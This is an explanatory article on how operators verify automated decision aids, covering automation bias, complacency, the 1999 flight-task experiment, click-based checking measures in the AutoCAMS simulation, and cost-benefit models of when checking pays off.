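# How operators check automated advice: selective sampling of information and less attentive processing

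## Automated advice and the errors it can cause

A decision aid is an automated system that helps a person supervise a process. It may alert the person to a problem, recommend a diagnosis or an action, or do both. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) lists examples ranging from spell-checkers to alarm filters in control rooms, collision warnings in vehicles and monitors at hospital bedsides. The operator is the person who supervises the process and decides whether to accept the aid's advice. Operators usually also have access to the raw data, which are the readings they could use to judge the state of the process without the aid. They can therefore catch a wrong recommendation before acting on it, but they quite often fail to do so.

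Suppose an operator looks after a water tank that a pump fills through an inlet valve and a factory drains at a steady rate. An alarm sounds, and the automated aid reports that the inlet valve is blocked and recommends sending a repair crew. Before sending anyone, the operator can check the tank level and the inlet flow meter. If there is only one fault, these two readings are enough to test the diagnosis. A falling level with zero flow confirms that the valve is blocked, a falling level with normal flow points to a leak, and a steady level with zero flow points to a broken meter.

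Each such reading is a parameter. The necessary parameters are the smallest set that settles whether the diagnosis is right, which in this case are the level and the inflow. The relevant parameters are all those useful for checking the diagnosis, including the necessary ones. A graph of the level over the past hour is relevant but not necessary. Checking, or verification, means comparing the aid's advice with the raw data before accepting it, and proactive sampling means actively calling up or looking at parameters to do so. Laboratory tasks such as AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system, are set up in much the same way.

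The aid at the tank has two functions. Its alert function is to sound the alarm, and its recommendation function is to name the blocked valve and the repair. Either can fail while the other works. The tank may drain without an alarm, or the alarm may correctly signal a problem while the message names the wrong fault.

### Omission and commission errors

An omission error, which involves the aid's alert function, is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not announce it. For example, if the tank leaks but no alarm sounds, an operator who is busy with something else may do nothing. A commission error, which involves the recommendation function, is following the aid's recommendation when it is wrong, such as sending a crew to the valve when the water is leaking through a crack.

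Alberdi and colleagues connect commission and omission errors to Joachim Meyer's distinction between two ways of following a warning system. Compliance is acting because the system gives a warning, and reliance is doing nothing because it gives none. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. Simple aids combine an alert and an instruction in one message, such as "gauge 2 is in the red, press button 2." An operator who obeys that message when gauge 2 is normal has made a commission error, even though the false alert came first.

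Omission errors can be fatal. On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people on board. In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) recounts the official finding that the crew had not used the taxi checklist to confirm that the wing flaps and slats were extended, and that the take-off warning system, which should have alerted them, was not working. The checklist would have exposed the problem without an alert.

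Omission errors are easily confused with unchecked parameters, which are necessary readings that the operator did not look at. An omission error occurs when the aid fails to announce a problem and the operator does not respond to it. Suppose the aid advises the operator at the tank that the valve is blocked, and the operator reads the level but sends the repair crew without checking the flow meter. The inflow is then an unchecked parameter. If the valve really is blocked, skipping that reading may have no consequence. If the true fault is a leak, the operator has made a commission error by following wrong advice. Unchecked parameters can contribute to either type of error, so the number of unchecked parameters is not a count of errors.

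### Complacency and automation bias

"Complacency", one of two names researchers use for relying too much on automation, came from aviation incident reports. In 1976 Charles Billings and colleagues included it in the coding manual of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US programme that collects incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. Their definition, which Prinzel reproduces, was a self-satisfaction that may lead to a lapse of vigilance through "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, defined it in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". He had noticed how often the word appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and proposed that researchers study complacency to develop countermeasures.

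Both definitions describe a state of mind, which an investigator can only infer afterwards from what the crew did or failed to do, so the term is easy to apply but hard to test. Critics cited in SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an encyclopedia entry for people in aviation safety, object that the word replaces one large term with another instead of breaking it into smaller parts, and so gives an illusion of understanding. Alberdi and colleagues, drawing partly on the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, add the moral objection that saying automation makes people complacent implies the operator is at fault, when the problem is often the design of the tool. In their own study of computer aids for reading mammograms, people made more errors with the aid on some cases while also saying that they mistrusted it, which is hard to explain as complacency.

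Defining complacency by behaviour avoids much of this. Complacency then means monitoring or checking automation less than a stated standard requires. At the tank, the standard might be "look at both necessary parameters before accepting a diagnosis". An operator who looks at only one falls short of it, whatever their mood and whether or not they deserve blame. The definition depends heavily on the standard, which somebody has to justify.

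The term "automation bias" came from research on decision-making. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the standard definition in 1996, writing that people use an aid's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information themselves. Alberdi and colleagues trace the phrase to work by Mosier and others with pilots in simulated flight, where both kinds of error appeared. Aviation Today, a trade publication, describes one such simulation, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the alerting system to give a false warning of an engine fire, after reminding the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

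Complacency and automation bias overlap. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, treat them as distinct but related forms of misuse. Complacency appears as poor monitoring of an automated process, and automation bias as decisions that rely too heavily on advice. But an operator who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the raw data fits both descriptions.

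### The 1999 flight experiment

None of this shows that the aid causes the errors, because an operator who misses an unannounced fault might have missed it without the aid too. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by giving people the same events with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and matching results.

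Eighty undergraduates completed eight trials of a simple flight task, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and another whenever one of four gauges entered a red zone. If three gauges went red together, the correct response was to press a reset button. A gauge that nobody responded to returned to normal after ten seconds. There were 100 such events.

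Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave instructions that contradicted the instruments on six others. The other half of the students had only the instruments.

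With the aid, students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one student never did so, and 23% did so every time. These percentages agree with the ones that Aviation Today reported from the journal article. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but the means in its results give 59%.)

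The omission result is stronger than the commission result because it has a control group. Students without an aid were able to notice the same six events, so the difficulty of the events cannot explain why the aided group missed so many. The commission result has no such comparison, because students without an aid received no bad advice to follow. It is still persuasive because students were told that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. If they noticed that the two conflicted, they had no good reason to side with the aid.

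Even so, the aided group did better overall. The table gives the average number of events that each group handled correctly.

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the unaided total minus the other rows, and it is plausible because those students had no wrong advice to follow. For the silent events any response counted, even a press of the wrong button, which probably inflates both groups' scores in that row. Compared with the unaided students, those with the aid caught about 11 more events where it was right, about two fewer where it was silent and about four fewer where it was wrong, for a net gain of five. If the rates in each row stayed the same, this advantage would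 disappear once the aid was silent on roughly one event in ten and wrong on another one in ten. It would disappear sooner where missing one event does more harm than catching several does good.

The students underestimated the aid, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81%, and they underestimated the correctness of its instructions by a similar amount. Students made more errors when they believed more strongly that the aid helped them respond accurately, or that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Both beliefs correlated with omission errors at 0.44 and with commission errors at around 0.6. Students answered these questions after the session, so the beliefs may partly describe what they had just done. In Aviation Today, Skitka's explanations include a preference for mental shortcuts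 and a habit of treating the computer as an authority or as a team member who can share the work. The experiment did not test these explanations against one another.

The study shows that people can miss more of the same events when they have an aid than when they have none, but the 41% and 65% figures are not reliable estimates for working cockpits. The participants were students earning course credit, who had ten seconds to catch each gauge event while doing a continuous joystick task, and their aid went wrong on 12 events in 100.

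### Three routes to a commission error

In the 1999 experiment a commission error was a button press that matched the aid's wrong instruction. The press itself cannot reveal whether the student had looked at the gauge. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick saw that more than one process might lie behind it: the error could come, in words that Manzey and colleagues quote, from "not seeking out confirmatory or disconfirmatory information, or discounting other sources of information". Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which also models how experience with an aid feeds back into checking, distinguish three routes. Each could lead the operator at the tank to send a crew to the valve when the real fault is a leak:

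- **Reduced proactive sampling.** The operator sees that the level is falling, never calls up the inflow, and sends the crew.
- **Less attentive processing**, also called looking but not seeing. The operator calls up the inflow and looks straight at a normal reading, but does not take in what it shows, and sends the crew.
- **Discounting.** The operator reads the normal inflow, realises that it does not fit a blocked valve, decides that the aid must know better, and sends the crew.

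Manzey and colleagues regard only discounting as a decision bias in the strict sense, because the operator has the conflicting evidence in mind but gives it too little weight. They regard reduced sampling as the counterpart of complacency in monitoring. The routes to error also call for different remedies. Requiring operators to open every necessary reading would address reduced sampling but might not help with less attentive processing, where the operator has already opened the reading. Persuading operators to trust the instruments over the aid might help with discounting, but it would do little for someone who has not noticed that the two disagree.

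## How researchers measure what an operator checks

Reduced sampling, less attentive processing and discounting can all lead to the same wrong button press, so researchers need a record of what the operator looked at beforehand to tell them apart. Error counts are a poor substitute because, while the aid is right, an operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it makes no more commission errors than a colleague who tests every diagnosis. Operators can also get a fault wrong for reasons unrelated to the aid. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, one of the 14 participants who worked without an aid failed to identify the fault that the aid misdiagnosed for everyone else.

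It is also circular to call a crew complacent because they missed a fault and then explain the missed fault by their complacency. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), called for a standard that does not depend on the outcome. The researcher works out what a well-informed operator ought to look at, and how often, and then compares real operators with that standard. Behaviour that matches it is "eutactic", looking less often is complacent, and looking more often is sceptical. Even a eutactic operator will sometimes miss a signal, because nobody can watch everything at once and it can be rational to look only rarely at a dependable instrument.

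To judge whether an operator monitors a process closely enough, researchers need to know how often the operator should look at it. That rate is hard to justify because it depends on how often failures occur and how serious the consequences are. Checking is easier to assess when an aid gives advice. Once the aid has diagnosed a fault, researchers can identify which readings would show whether the diagnosis is right, then see whether the operator opened them. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bahner, Hueper and Manzey first measured complacency this way in 2008, using AutoCAMS.

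### One fault in AutoCAMS

AutoCAMS is based on the Cabin Air Management System, which Hockey, Wastell and Sauer built to study how stress affects complex work. In version 2.0, which Manzey and colleagues used, five life-support subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The system normally keeps them all within their target ranges by itself. Nine different malfunctions can occur in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve, a valve stuck open and a defective sensor.

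When the system detects a fault, a red master alarm comes on and a counter starts showing the elapsed time. The aid, whose full name is the Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent, displays a diagnosis. There are three versions of the aid. The simplest gives only the diagnosis and leaves the rest to the operator. Another adds a list of actions for the operator to carry out, and the most automated version carries out the actions itself once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

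The screen shows where the tanks, flow meters and history graphs are, but hides their readings. The operator has to click on an item to see its reading, which disappears after ten seconds. In one case from the second experiment, the aid proposed a fault that would leave nitrogen flowing at its standard rate, but the real flow was much lower. An operator who clicked on the nitrogen flow meter could see that the diagnosis could not be right, and could click again if ten seconds was too short.

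The operator then sends a repair order, either by choosing one from a maintenance menu or, with the most automated aid, by confirming the diagnosis. A repair takes 60 seconds, and with the two simpler aids the operator has to keep the affected subsystem in range during that time. If the order was right, the alarm turns green and the subsystem runs by itself again. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete. The only penalty for a commission error within the task is therefore extra time and effort.

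The operator also has two side tasks throughout. One is to record the carbon dioxide value every 60 seconds, and an entry counts as punctual only if it is made within five seconds of the full minute. The other is to click on a "communication link" icon as fast as possible when it appears, which happens at random intervals about twice a minute. Opening a reading therefore takes time away from other work, as it would in a real control room.

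Before the measured trials, participants spent a session of about four hours learning to find and manage the faults without an aid, and had to pass a test. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before starting a repair. So when a participant leaves a necessary reading unopened, neither ignorance of the procedure nor a belief that the aid could not fail is a likely reason.

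### From a list of readings to a score

The standard comes from a task analysis. For each fault, the researchers work through the symptoms and list the necessary and the relevant parameters.

The number of necessary checks depends on the fault. Manzey and colleagues count two parameters for the simplest faults and three or four for those of medium complexity. The hardest faults require two parameters and two interventions, because two diagnoses fit the same readings and the operator has to act on the system to find out which is right. For these faults, the score counts correct interventions as well as opened readings. A participant who opened both parameters but tried neither intervention would score 50%, having completed two of the four steps.

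Researchers take four measures from the log of mouse clicks. The share of necessary parameters is the number the operator opened divided by the number on the list of necessary parameters. The share of relevant parameters is calculated the same way from the longer list of relevant parameters. Checking time runs from the alarm to the first repair order, whether or not that order is correct. Time per parameter is meant to measure how long the operator spent on each reading. Manzey and colleagues give no formula for it, but the obvious formula is checking time divided by the number of parameters opened.

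An invented case shows how the scores work. Suppose that the alarm sounds and the aid diagnoses a defective pressure sensor. The task analysis lists four necessary parameters:

- the pressure graph, to see whether the reading has left its target range
- the nitrogen tank level, which would fall too fast if the tank were leaking
- the oxygen flow, which would be abnormal if the mixer valve had failed
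- the nitrogen flow, which would be low if the nitrogen valve were blocked

Three more readings are relevant but not necessary, so there are seven relevant parameters. The operator opens the pressure graph, the nitrogen tank level, the oxygen flow and one of these three readings, and confirms the diagnosis 24 seconds after the alarm.

| Measure | Formula | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of necessary parameters | necessary parameters opened ÷ all necessary parameters | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
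| Share of relevant parameters | relevant parameters opened ÷ all relevant parameters | 4 ÷ 7 = 57% |
| Checking time | time of first repair order − time of alarm | 24 seconds |
| Time per parameter | checking time ÷ parameters opened | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 seconds |

This operator did not check the nitrogen flow, so if the real fault is a blocked nitrogen valve, they missed the one reading that contradicts the aid. A second operator who opens the nitrogen flow but skips the oxygen flow also scores 75%, yet would have had the evidence of the blocked valve on the screen. The share gives every necessary parameter the same weight, although in any particular failure of the aid only some of them contradict it.

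A group's mean percentage depends on the mix of faults, because leaving one reading unopened lowers the score by 25 percentage points on a fault with four necessary parameters and by 50 on a fault with two. A mean of 90% could also come from many people who each skip a reading occasionally or from a few who skip most of them. For the fault that the aid gets wrong, researchers therefore usually record only whether the operator opened every necessary parameter, rather than a percentage.

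The score also depends on which parameters the researchers count. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), participants opened on average 60% of the parameters that the researchers call relevant for verifying a diagnosis. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants opened on average 93.5% of the necessary parameters. These figures can't be compared directly, because the studies used different versions of the task and the later score leaves out readings that an efficient operator might reasonably skip. An operator who learns which readings are enough to verify a diagnosis, and stops opening the others, will open a smaller share of the relevant parameters but be just as well protected against a wrong diagnosis.

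Checking time needs even more caution, because it includes everything that happens between the alarm and the repair order. The operator may spend some of those seconds recording carbon dioxide, clicking on the link icon or searching the repair menu. Manzey and colleagues found that participants with the most automated aid identified faults in about 21 seconds, against about 28 with the simpler versions, and concluded that the first group accepted the diagnosis more quickly. Part of the difference may arise because those participants only had to confirm, while the others had to pick the repair order themselves. Time per parameter has the same problem if researchers calculate it from the total. It is more informative when the same person uses the same aid throughout, because the menu is then unlikely to explain a jump in seconds per reading.

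All four measures start at the alarm, so they cannot show what operators do when the aid is silent. To study that, Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings per minute a participant opened in the last 120 seconds before each fault, when the aid indicated that all was well. They also withheld the alarm for two faults, and recorded an omission error if the participant had not switched on the alarm mode by the time a parameter passed the outer boundary of its target range. Participants who noticed late but before that point made no error by this rule. Because there is no normative list to compare the readings per minute against, they can show that one group looked around more than another, but not whether either group looked enough. Moray and Inagaki wanted a standard for judging that.

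### Clicks, gaze and recall

In the 1999 flight experiment the gauges were always in view, so the students could look at them without leaving a trace. AutoCAMS covers the readings until the operator clicks on them, and it logs the time of each click. The log shows when the operator had access to a reading, but not whether the operator then studied the number for ten seconds or turned at once to the carbon dioxide field.

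A missing click is stronger evidence than a click. If the reading stayed covered from the alarm to the repair order, the operator cannot have read it during that time. A missing click can mislead mainly when the operator opened the reading shortly before the alarm and remembered it, because Manzey and colleagues did not count clicks outside that interval.

A drawback of AutoCAMS is its artificial display. In many workplaces operators can glance at a gauge, whereas in AutoCAMS every look takes a deliberate mouse movement. This extra effort could discourage checking, but it could also make checking more thorough than usual, since people who have gone to the trouble of opening a reading may be more inclined to use it. Researchers cannot tell from click data alone which effect is larger.

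Eye tracking lets the researcher use an ordinary display without covers. A camera follows the eyes and records fixations, the short periods in which the gaze rests on one spot. A fixation proves that the operator's gaze was on the instrument, but a missing fixation is weaker evidence than a missing click that the operator didn't check it. People can pick up a warning light or a large moving pointer from the corner of the eye.

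A fixation also doesn't prove that the person took anything in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at the indicator for the mode of their flight management system and still made errors about the mode. *Inattentional blindness*, a wiki entry, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Eye tracking showed that most of the 83% of radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at its location. They had no reason to expect a gorilla, whereas an operator who opens the nitrogen flow has chosen to look for that value. The experiment shows that people can look directly at something without noticing it, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens when people check an aid.

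Researchers have to ask operators what they took in. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of what became the second experiment, describes the procedure. At the last fault of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the participant had accepted or rejected it. The participant then answered questions about which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which parameters they had opened to verify it, and how the critical parameters related to one another. These relations matter because two similar faults may differ only in how two readings relate, such as a flow and a tank level.

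By comparing the answers with the click log, the researchers sorted each commission error into one of three groups:

- If the log showed an unopened necessary parameter, they put the error down to incomplete checking.
- If the participant had opened everything necessary but could not report what it showed, they classed the error as checking without awareness, which corresponds to less attentive processing.
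- If the participant had opened everything and could report the contradiction, they classed it as discounting.

Recall questions come closer to measuring understanding than clicks or gaze do, but an operator can take in a reading and later forget it. Four of the 77 participants who had caught the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the necessary parameters they had opened, so a failure of recall does not by itself prove inattention. People may also reconstruct what they cannot remember. Someone who believes the aid's diagnosis can work out what the nitrogen flow should have been and sincerely report that. A participant might also remember a low flow correctly but realize only when questioned that it conflicted with the diagnosis. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the participant had discounted the reading, rather than failed to connect it with the diagnosis.

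Asking people to list what they looked at also shows them what the experimenter cares about, and they will probably check differently from then on. The questions therefore came only after the last fault. Reichenbach and colleagues told all the participants to expect five 30-minute blocks, although some would do one block and the others four, so that nobody could tell when the session would end. The procedure yields one set of answers per person, whereas a click log covers every fault in the session. On the faults without questions, time per parameter can serve as an indirect sign of attention.

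### Who took part, and for how long

The participants in all these studies were engineering students, 24 in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues and 56 and 88 in the two by Manzey and colleagues. No one in the first two groups had used the simulation before. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, which is reasonable for technical understanding. But the students had learned the plant at most a few days earlier, and an experienced operator may be able to tell from one graph what a student needs three readings to establish. An expert who skipped the other readings could therefore look careless when judged against a list of the parameters a newcomer needs to check.

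The number of failures is a tighter limit. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, each participant with an aid received 18 correct diagnoses and then a single wrong one. Each person could therefore make at most one commission error, and in a group of 14, one person more or less changes the error rate by seven percentage points. The checking scores are much steadier because they are based on all 18 earlier faults. However, they measure how people checked while the aid was right, which is only a rough guide to what they did when it was wrong.

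The experiments used so few failures because people soon learn to distrust an aid that is often wrong, and the researchers wanted to know what happens when a dependable aid fails unexpectedly. In a real control room, operators would experience that dependability over months or years, but the longest sessions here lasted a few hours. Manzey and colleagues say it is difficult to assess how this affected the strength of what they observed.

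## Which parameters operators check and when checking less is rational

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it made its only mistake, so most of the session shows how people check an aid that has not yet made a mistake. The 56 students worked in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand, and the other three each used a different version of the aid. Everyone worked without an aid for the first 40 minutes. The three aided groups then used it for three 40-minute blocks, each with six faults that the aid diagnosed correctly.

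In the first block, the groups' first repair order was right for 81% to 87% of faults. This rose to about 100% in the groups with the aid and 91% in the group without it. The aid's diagnoses had all been right up to that point, so checking them did not improve these scores.

Participants cut back selectively. Over the three aided blocks, they opened a shrinking share of the relevant parameters but still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones, a share that did not differ reliably between blocks or versions of the aid. An operator at the water tank who did the same would stop opening the graph of the past hour but keep reading the level and the inflow. Manzey and colleagues see this as participants learning to check efficiently, since they dropped only readings they could do without. Dropping these readings probably saved them little time, because the time from the alarm to the first repair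 order did not fall reliably across the blocks.

Checks were less complete when they took more work:

| Complexity of the fault | What a full check requires | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | two readings | 97.6% |
| Medium | three or four readings | 93.1% |
| High | two readings and two interventions | 91.1% |

These small differences matter because an operator may need every step to catch a particular wrong diagnosis. If participants skipped steps at random, they would have completed about 95% of the checks on the simplest faults, 75% to 81% on medium faults and 69% on the hardest. The real proportions would be higher if people who skipped one step tended to skip others in the same check.

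### When the aid does more of the work

Users of the most automated aid completed fewer steps than the other two groups on the hardest faults, but the three groups did not differ on the easier ones. Most users of this aid opened both necessary readings but tended to skip the test interventions, which distinguish the two diagnoses that fit those readings. Someone who stops after the readings knows that the aid's diagnosis is possible but has not ruled out the alternative.

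Manzey and colleagues explain this by the work that followed the diagnosis. Users of the most automated aid never had to work the controls after a repair order, and they seem to have carried this habit over into checking. The other two groups worked the controls in every repair. Lack of practice may also have made intervening feel like more effort to users of the most automated aid. The experiment cannot separate habit from effort, but the consequences of a mistake do not explain the result. If anything, these users had more reason to check, because a wrong repair order would have forced them into manual control that the aid normally spared them.

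An earlier experiment with essentially the same task had the opposite result. *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of support. At the lowest level, operators had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the middle level, the system diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery plan, and at the highest it also carried out the plan unless the operator vetoed it. When the support failed completely, as it did in 10% of the trials, operators took longer to identify faults, and they slowed down more at the middle level than at the highest. While the support was working, operators at the highest level spent more time checking its diagnoses. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that handing over the recovery work had freed operators to assess the fault.

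Manzey and colleagues point out two problems with that conclusion. Participants improved a lot with practice, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and the highest level of support gave operators a fixed interval in which to use their veto. The system always waited for this interval to end before starting the repair, so checking during it caused no delay. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the repair began as soon as the operator confirmed the diagnosis, so every second of checking delayed it. This difference could be enough to explain why the operators with the veto checked more. If so, a designer could encourage checking by building in a short wait, but nobody can safely infer this from two experiments that also differed in other ways.

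In both of these experiments the operator had to judge one diagnosis against a handful of readings. Judging a plan is more open-ended, because a plan can be workable and still be worse than another that nobody has considered. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights in response to problems such as storms along the route. The pilots had on average 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. Each used one of three systems, with ten pilots per system:

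- With the simplest, pilots sketched a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- Another system added a search tool. Pilots could set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer found the shortest route within them.
- The most automated system had both tools and also proposed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey report that pilots who received a finished plan explored fewer alternatives. For example, two pilots used different systems to work on a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. A line of thunderstorms lay across the planned route and rose higher than the aircraft could climb. The pilot with the sketching system drew one route north of the storms and one south, allowed for the storms moving further south than forecast, and chose the northern route because the southern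 one was much longer. The pilot with the search tool had already decided that north looked best. The computer found a northern route, and the pilot checked it for turbulence and rain, compared it with the original plan and accepted it. Both pilots chose a northern route, so the second lost nothing by exploring less.

Accepting the computer's plan was riskier in a case the researchers chose because the computer handled it badly. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested a poor route. The pilots had enough information to notice this. They could compare the aircraft's position with the current and forecast weather, and they knew from experience how far off a forecast can be. But a pilot who started from the computer's suggestion might never make that comparison.

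But exploring fewer alternatives is not necessarily a mistake. If the computer usually finds a good route, another hour of searching will usually turn up nothing better, and pilots have other work to do. Calling the pilots complacent, or the AutoCAMS participants efficient, requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

### Theories of where to look

Researchers studied that problem for instruments long before they studied decision aids. John Senders (1964) observed that operators need to look more often at a dial that changes quickly than at one that changes slowly. Communication engineers had already proved how often a changing signal must be sampled to reconstruct it. If its fastest component completes W cycles per minute, an observer needs at least 2W looks per minute. Suppose the inflow at the water tank can rise and fall once a minute, while the level takes ten minutes to do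 the same. The operator needs to look at the inflow at least every 30 seconds and at the level at least every five minutes.

When Senders had people watch dials that moved at different speeds, they did look more often at the faster ones. They looked at the slow dials somewhat more often than the theory requires and at the fast dials somewhat less. The theory assumes that the observer wants to follow every change in a dial's reading, so it requires equally frequent looks at two dials that move at the same speed, even if one warns of an explosion and the other shows room temperature.

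Thomas Sheridan (1970) added costs and benefits. A look takes time or effort, but information becomes less useful as it ages, so the supervisor has to find the interval at which the two balance. A simplified version shows how this works. Let each look cost c, and let the expected loss per minute from relying on old information grow in proportion to its age, at a rate k. If the supervisor looks every T minutes, the average cost per minute is

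c/T + kT/2.

As looks become rarer, the first term shrinks and the second grows, and their sum is smallest when T = √(2c/k). With c = 2 and k = 1, the best interval is two minutes. If looking becomes four times as burdensome, the best interval doubles to four minutes, and if old information becomes four times as harmful, it halves to one. A supervisor who looks rarely may therefore be doing the right thing if each look is burdensome or little can go wrong between looks.

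Senders and Sheridan worked out how often people should look. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, is meant to predict where people do look. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its additive form the model is

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV,

where P(A) is the chance that a person attends to a particular area. S is how much the area stands out, EF is the effort of moving attention there, EX is how often the person expects new information there, and V is how much that information matters to the task. The lower-case letters are weights that set how strongly each factor counts. Some versions multiply expectancy by value, so that a display attracts little attention if it changes constantly but does not matter.

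Wickens and colleagues treat expectancy and value as the factors an ideal observer would follow. Salience can draw the eye to a flashing icon irrelevant to the task, and effort can keep people from checking an important display that is awkward to reach.

SEEV fits the AutoCAMS results fairly well. All the readings are hidden until the operator clicks, so none stands out much more than the others. Participants dropped the readings that were relevant but not necessary, which have the least value for checking a diagnosis. Some also skipped test interventions, which have high value but take the most effort. But this explanation came after the fact, and the model has four weights that a researcher can adjust. The model also does not explain why only users of the most automated aid skipped the interventions so often, unless the effort was greater for them.

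### When a check is worth its cost

Moray used this kind of reasoning to question the evidence for complacency, first in a 2000 paper with Inagaki and again in a 2003 paper of his own. An operator has limited attention and several things to watch. The less often a piece of automation fails, the less the operator gains by watching it instead of something else. The operator should therefore check highly reliable automation only rarely, and perfectly reliable automation never. On this view, neither rare checks nor a missed failure proves that an operator was complacent.

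The same reasoning gives a simple rule for advice. Let p be the chance that the aid's advice is wrong and L the loss that the operator would avoid by finding this out in time. Let d be the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, and c the cost of the check, including any delay. An operator who accepts the advice without checking faces an expected loss of p × L. One who checks pays c and still suffers the loss when the check fails to reveal the error, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is better when

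c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

**p × d × L > c.**

The table applies the rule to the tank, with invented numbers. The aid has diagnosed a blocked valve, and sending the repair crew to the wrong place normally costs €2,000.

| Situation | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aid, readings on the screen | 0.02 | 0.9 | €2,000 | €36 | €2 | Yes |
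| Very reliable aid | 0.0005 | 0.9 | €2,000 | €0.90 | €2 | No |
| Very reliable aid, but a leak would flood a street | 0.0005 | 0.9 | €100,000 | €45 | €2 | Yes |
| Ordinary aid, but someone has to drive to the tank to read the meter | 0.02 | 0.9 | €2,000 | €36 | €60 | No |

The very reliable aid supports Moray's point when a mistake costs €2,000, but not when a mistake would flood a street, even though the aid is equally reliable in both cases. High reliability is therefore not enough to justify rare checks; the operator also has to know how much harm a mistake would do.

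The value of d depends on the operator as well as the instruments. If an operator opens the flow meter without taking in the number, d is close to zero, so the operator gains almost nothing for the effort of checking.

The rule also explains why dropping some readings and keeping others can be sensible. The operator should value each further reading only for the errors it would reveal that earlier readings would not. Suppose that the aid is wrong 2% of the time when it reports a blocked valve. In three quarters of those cases the true fault is a leak, which the flow meter would reveal, and in the rest it is a broken meter, which the tank level would reveal. Reading the flow is worth 0.02 × 0.75 × €2,000 = €30, and reading the level is worth €10. Once the operator has read both, the graph of the past hour reveals no further errors, so it is not worth opening even if that costs very little.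 Participants in the first AutoCAMS experiment behaved much like this when they dropped relevant readings and kept nearly all the necessary ones.

The p in the rule has to be the chance of error for the particular kind of message, which can differ greatly from the aid's overall error rate. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) tested an automated threat detector that was right 62% of the time overall in one condition. It was right 96% of the time when it was silent but only 18% of the time when it raised an alarm, because real threats were rare. An operator who used the overall figure for both would check silences far too often and trust alarms far too readily.

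Schuler also sets out a fuller rule for alarms, which he credits to a 2024 work by Yang. It adds the possibility of ignoring the aid altogether. If the alarm is probably false, the operator may do better to disregard it without looking, just as an operator may do better to accept an alarm that is probably true. Checking is worthwhile only if it beats both of these options. In the notation used above, and with a check that always reveals the truth, two conditions have to hold:

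- p × (loss from acting on a false alarm) > c
- (1 − p) × (loss from ignoring a true alarm) > c

The first is the simple rule with d = 1. The second matters for aids that are often wrong. Together they mean that checking is most useful when the operator is most uncertain, and that it is rational to check a very bad aid as rarely as a very good one.

### People who check more than they should

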